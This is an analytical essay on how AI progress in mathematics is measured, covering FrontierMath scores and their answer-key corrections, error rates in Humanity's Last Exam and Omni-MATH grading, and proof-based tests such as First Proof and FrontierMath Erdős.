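When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported that the model solved about a quarter of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the previous best score at 2.0%.

In Epoch AI's own tests, o3 did much worse. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives Epoch AI's ranking as of September 2025, with GPT-5 first at 24.83%, followed by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and o3. Epoch AI had measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 10%, so o3 must have scored about 10% or less.

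Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's results differ from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It may have let the model compute for longer. The results may also differ because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of 180 problems is 45, so if the larger set contains the smaller, o3 would still have scored about 15% even if it had failed every added problem. The rest of the gap has to come from the set-up or from differences between the version OpenAI tested and the one it released. A larger token budget alone probably adds only a few points. When Epoch AI gave GPT-5 ten times the usual budget, the model's score rose from 25% to 29%. Epoch made the larger budget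 its standard in November 2025.

### How many problems were within reach in October 2025

A score of 29% could mean that GPT-5 reliably solved 29% of the problems and could not solve the others, or that it had some chance of solving nearly all of them. To find out which, Epoch AI ran the model 32 times on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3 and published the results in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025).

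| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Some earlier work had found that pass@N rises by a constant amount each time the number of attempts doubles, which would mean that a model could solve every problem given enough attempts. Here the gain shrank by about one point with each doubling. If that continues, another doubling will add about half a point and pass@N will level off below 50%. Pass@N is a meaningful measure here only because the answers are so hard to guess. On a multiple-choice test, a model that chose at random would have a pass@32 close to 100%.

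As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. This rules out the possibility that many of the unsolved problems need only a few more attempts, but the model could still have a very small chance of solving them. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time, so it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Even if all ten problems were like that, 132 attempts at each would produce no solution more than a quarter of the time.

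Epoch AI then pooled all 127 runs it had from several developers' models. Together, the runs had solved 165 problems, or 57%. Most of these were solved by more than one group of models, and the 32 GPT-5 runs solved just one problem that no other model had. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other model had, probably because it was the only one that could search the web.

The 70% ceiling is that 57% plus some guesswork. Extrapolating the two curves added about 7 points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Epoch AI had no curve for the remaining models, so it assumed that they would gain as much as ChatGPT Agent, about 6 points, and that none of these gains overlapped. Both assumptions push the estimate up, so 70% is best read as a generous upper limit for the models of October 2025.

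### From 40% to 94%

By the end of 2025 the best score on Tiers 1–3 was 40.7%, and in early 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives 94% for September 2026. Todd doesn't name the tiers, but his 40% for the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's number, so he is almost certainly using the same series. In August 2025 he had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most.

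The 70% ceiling was an estimate of what the models of October 2025 could do with unlimited retries, so the higher scores of newer models don't refute it. Someone would have to rerun the old models and get past 70% to do that. The new models passed 70% because they could solve problems the old ones could not. Epoch AI had suggested checking whether rising scores came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or from other problems, which would mean new ability. Only 57% of the problems had ever been solved by October 2025, so a score of 94% has to include around a hundred that no model had solved by then.

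However, some of those hundred problems may have seemed unsolvable only because their answer keys were wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, with corrections to 123 problems in Tiers 1–3. A model that gave the right answer to a problem with a wrong key would have been marked wrong every time, even over 32 runs. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which now looks far too low, so the older models might have done better on the corrected set than its estimate implies.

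Tier 4 went the same way, only faster:

| Date | System | Tier 4 score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 19% | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 38% | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google) | 48% | Epoch AI |
| September 2026, second version | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.0% | OpenAI |
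| September 2026, second version | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% | OpenAI |

The Google system's 48% is not quite comparable with the scores above it, because it had no limit on tokens or model calls. The jump from 48% to 83% is also partly due to the second version, in which Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. That left 41 private problems, so GPT-6 Astra, at 97.6%, missed one.

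The problem it missed had already been solved by an earlier model. The Chinese technology writer henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI had thought that some Tier 4 problems might take models decades to solve, but they lasted 14 months. It had already turned to problems that no mathematician has solved, publishing *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) on the first of that month.

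## Wrong answer keys, and what a correct answer shows

Both ways of replacing MATH depend on correct answer keys. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In June 2026 it raised the figure to 42%.

### The correction of FrontierMath

At first the errors turned up one at a time. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its marking program had rejected correct answers from three OpenAI models to one Tier 4 problem, and that another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement. A public sample problem also had a faulty statement. Several models had correctly solved it as written, but the key gave the answer to the problem its author had intended.

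Epoch AI then used AI to help check the whole benchmark. On 11 May it announced that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), this version corrects 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and drops five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affect 147 of the original 350 problems.

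Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a technology consultancy, reports that early human reviews had found errors in only about one problem in 20. Reviewing was hard because a full independent check of a problem takes about as much work as solving it again.

The corrections raised every model's score and left the rankings similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The newsletter doesn't give before-and-after scores for individual models. Digital Applied reports some from a secondary leaderboard, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rises from 35.4% to 72.5% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which cites Epoch AI, puts GPT-5.5's corrected Tier 4 score at about 75%.

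The corrections alone can't quite explain a jump that large. GPT-5.5's 35.4% was 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and its 72.5% is about 30 of the 41 in the new one. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, and Epoch AI had dropped none of the 17 it solved earlier, it would now have 29. Most of the rise probably comes from the corrections, but a luckier second run or a change in the set-up must also have helped.

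It makes sense that the rankings held. If 42% of the problems are faulty and no model can solve them, every model's score is 58% of what it should be, and the order stays the same. But the gaps between models also shrink, so a true lead of ten points shows up as about six.

The correction casts more doubt on the 70% ceiling from October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated that another 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably out of reach. With 42% faulty instead of 10%, the reachable and faulty problems add up to 112%, so either the two groups overlap or the 70% was too high.

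A more informative figure is the number of problems that models had actually solved by then, which was 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Only 162 to 172 of those 290 were sound. Either the models had together solved nearly every sound problem, or they had matched the answer key on some faulty ones. Some matches are likely, because a model can guess what a misprinted statement was meant to say. But if a fifth of the benchmark's problems were sound but unsolved, models must have matched the key on nearly half of the faulty problems, which seems too many for errors that Epoch AI calls critical. Rerunning the 2025 models on the corrected problems would settle the question.

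### Why hard questions collect errors

Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and this kind of filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 10 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys, and that models solve 60% of the other 90 and never match a wrong key. The filter keeps all 10 questions with wrong keys but only 36 of the others, so the share with wrong keys rises from 10% to 22%. If models solve 90% of the others instead, only nine of those remain, and more than half of the test has wrong keys.

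For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 questions passed out of more than 70,000 attempts. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000. The real share could be quite different, because contributors may have submitted the same question several times in different wordings, and reviewers later removed more than 10,000 of the questions that passed.

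In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models tried it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, mostly because nobody on the project could establish the right answer.

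The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the tested models on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose statement or answer key was changed.

| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed only, original | Changed only, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
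| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points. The order of these five models stays the same, as it did on FrontierMath. The table also suggests that roughly 26% of the questions were faulty, since GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. The gains of most of the other models imply nearly the same figure.

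The paper comes from Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured it. A more serious concern is that the models' attempts helped reviewers decide which problems to check. Reviewers were probably less likely to check a wrong key that the models happened to match, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

For the models whose results the paper breaks down by subject, scores on the changed questions rose in every subject, including mathematics, with the largest gains in physics and in biology and medicine. Of the mathematics questions that failed the first check, 36.8% had an invalid answer, while over 92% had a valid statement. Of all the exam's roughly 1,000 mathematics questions, the share with invalid answers depends on how many of the 668 sound questions were mathematical, which the paper does not report.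 The share could range from about 13%, if all 668 were, to about 37%, if none were.

### When the judge is wrong

A correct key doesn't help if the judge model misreads the answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 contest problems. A mathematician read every problem statement twice and edited 647 (14.6%). Many edits only repaired formatting or restored missing information, and the team did not check the answer keys systematically, so 14.6% is not a rate of wrong answers.

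The mathematician also tagged 247 problems that exact-answer marking cannot handle. Some ask for a proof, but the answer key has only a phrase such as "Proven". Others refer to a picture that the benchmark leaves out. GPT-5 asked for the missing information in 28 of these cases. One judge marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong. One tagged problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problem statements of a 2023 tournament. GPT-5 answered correctly without being given the statements, which suggests they were in its training data.

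Ballon and colleagues then had two judges mark five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems. The judges were Omni-Judge, the small model that came with the benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from errors in the dataset. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time.

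The 96% figure applies only to the disagreements, which cover 8% of GPT-5's answers, so the audit implies that Omni-Judge misjudged roughly 7% of those answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. That is a lot when the best models score around 85%, and the errors did not affect all models equally. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, while the two judges nearly agreed on GPT-5's overall score. Using GPT-5 mini as the judge moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place, whereas the corrections to FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam did not change the rankings.

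In most of its mistakes, Omni-Judge failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. In a problem from a Chinese team selection test, the key gives the answer as the sum of min(*n* + 1 − *i*, 2*i* − 1) for *i* from 1 to *n*. GPT-5 answered *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. The two formulas agree for every *n* (both give 7 when *n* is 4, for example), but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because they looked different.

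Even a stronger judge has to grade against the answer key, which may be wrong. Another problem asks for all pairs of positive integers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, although (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 described all the solutions, but the judge, GPT-5 mini, marked the answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct.

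### From answers to proofs

Even perfect marking of final answers doesn't check the reasoning. On the Chinese selection-test problem, a model could try every permutation for *n* up to 5, get the values 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10, and earn full credit by guessing the formula from them without proving it.

In spring 2025, the three best models on MathArena, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 87% on final-answer contests, but all of them scored below 25% on the proofs of the 2025 USAMO. The USAMO's problems are also harder than those of the AIME, a final-answer contest, so the difference in format doesn't account for the whole gap.

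*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the same doubt to FrontierMath. Its author had tried OpenAI's models on other problems and got much worse results than the FrontierMath scores suggested, probably mainly because FrontierMath includes only final-answer problems. Elliot Glazer, the first author of the FrontierMath paper, replied in the comments that OpenAI had let its model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users can, and that the model often caught its own mistakes in that time. The post's author called this an interesting update but stood by many of the original points.

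Glazer's reply explains well why a user would see worse results than OpenAI did, but it doesn't show that a model with the right answer could also have proved it. The discussion also shows that arguments are much harder to mark than numbers. A commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gave Gemini the post's problem about a grasshopper on a number line. Gemini's output was that the problem had no solution and the official answer was wrong, and the commenter had to ask whether any mathematicians could comment.

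Proof scores improved within months. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that no model initially did well on the March 2025 USAMO, though o3-mini seemed to have much of the ability that many of the problems required. By May, Google's Deep Think had solved one of the harder USAMO problems. In July, systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language. Epoch AI was not very impressed, because the problems they solved were no harder than ones Deep Think had already solved. This progress supports the view that the early USAMO results reflected a temporary weakness. Final-answer scores in spring 2025 overstated what models could prove at the time, but they were a reasonable sign of what models would soon be able to prove.

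### Research problems with human referees

School olympiads are still far from research. First Proof, a non-profit run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems from its contributors' own work that they have solved but whose proofs they have not published. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), in Scientific American, reports that the best model got six or seven of ten problems right in the second round, in June 2026. Scientific American also reports that in one case the model used a strategy that the mathematicians who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

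For the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. All ten had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts graded the anonymised proofs, and wrong answers now lost points.

- ProofCouncil, software from an academic team that calls GPT-6 Astra many times, solved nine problems for $1,888.
- GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36.
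- A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none for about $2,000.

Kimi K3 had powered one of the systems that solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. The software around the model differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that being able to prove olympiad theorems is not enough to solve research problems. The referees also found faults that can't be detected by checking a final answer against a key. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average marks for exposition.

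This kind of grading is thorough but labor-intensive, since a new group of experts has to read every proof from every new system. The test also has only ten problems, so Astra's score of seven could easily be five or nine on another set.

### Problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark that uses neither answer keys nor referees. The benchmark consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and can use an offline library of papers but not the internet.

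This format depends on someone translating each conjecture into Lean correctly. Bloom reviewed the 18 translations that came from an AI pipeline. A model may also find a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean. In Epoch AI's example, an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

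In the first results, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, so these successes were not flukes, although the gap between two and zero could be luck. In the benchmark run, Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931, but that solution did not count because, at $405, it cost too much.

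These scores seem surprising given the famous problems that AI solved in 2026. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, which scored 0%, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that announced successes are "a numerator without a denominator". A company can let a model try hundreds of problems, spend without limit, have mathematicians guide it and publish only the successes. FrontierMath Erdős fixes the list and the budget in advance, allows no human guidance and counts every failure. Its list also excludes problems that AI had already solved by August. The filter for Humanity's Last Exam similarly removed questions that AI could answer, but it also collected questions with wrong answer keys, which can't happen here.

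Spending more does help. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Epoch AI got Astra to solve five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved by anyone, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. A quarter of the list was solved within about two months, while the best score under the benchmark's rules in September was 3%. The 3% is the chance that a given model solves a given problem from the list for $300, or about $10,000 per solution. The quarter includes everyone's efforts combined, at an unknown cost.

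A verified proof is certainly correct, but it need not contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous open problem, and that experts need time to tell whether a proof does more than that. A benchmark that supplies the statement also can't test the ability to work out what to prove. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that in his own research, working out which lemma to prove is often much harder than proving it.
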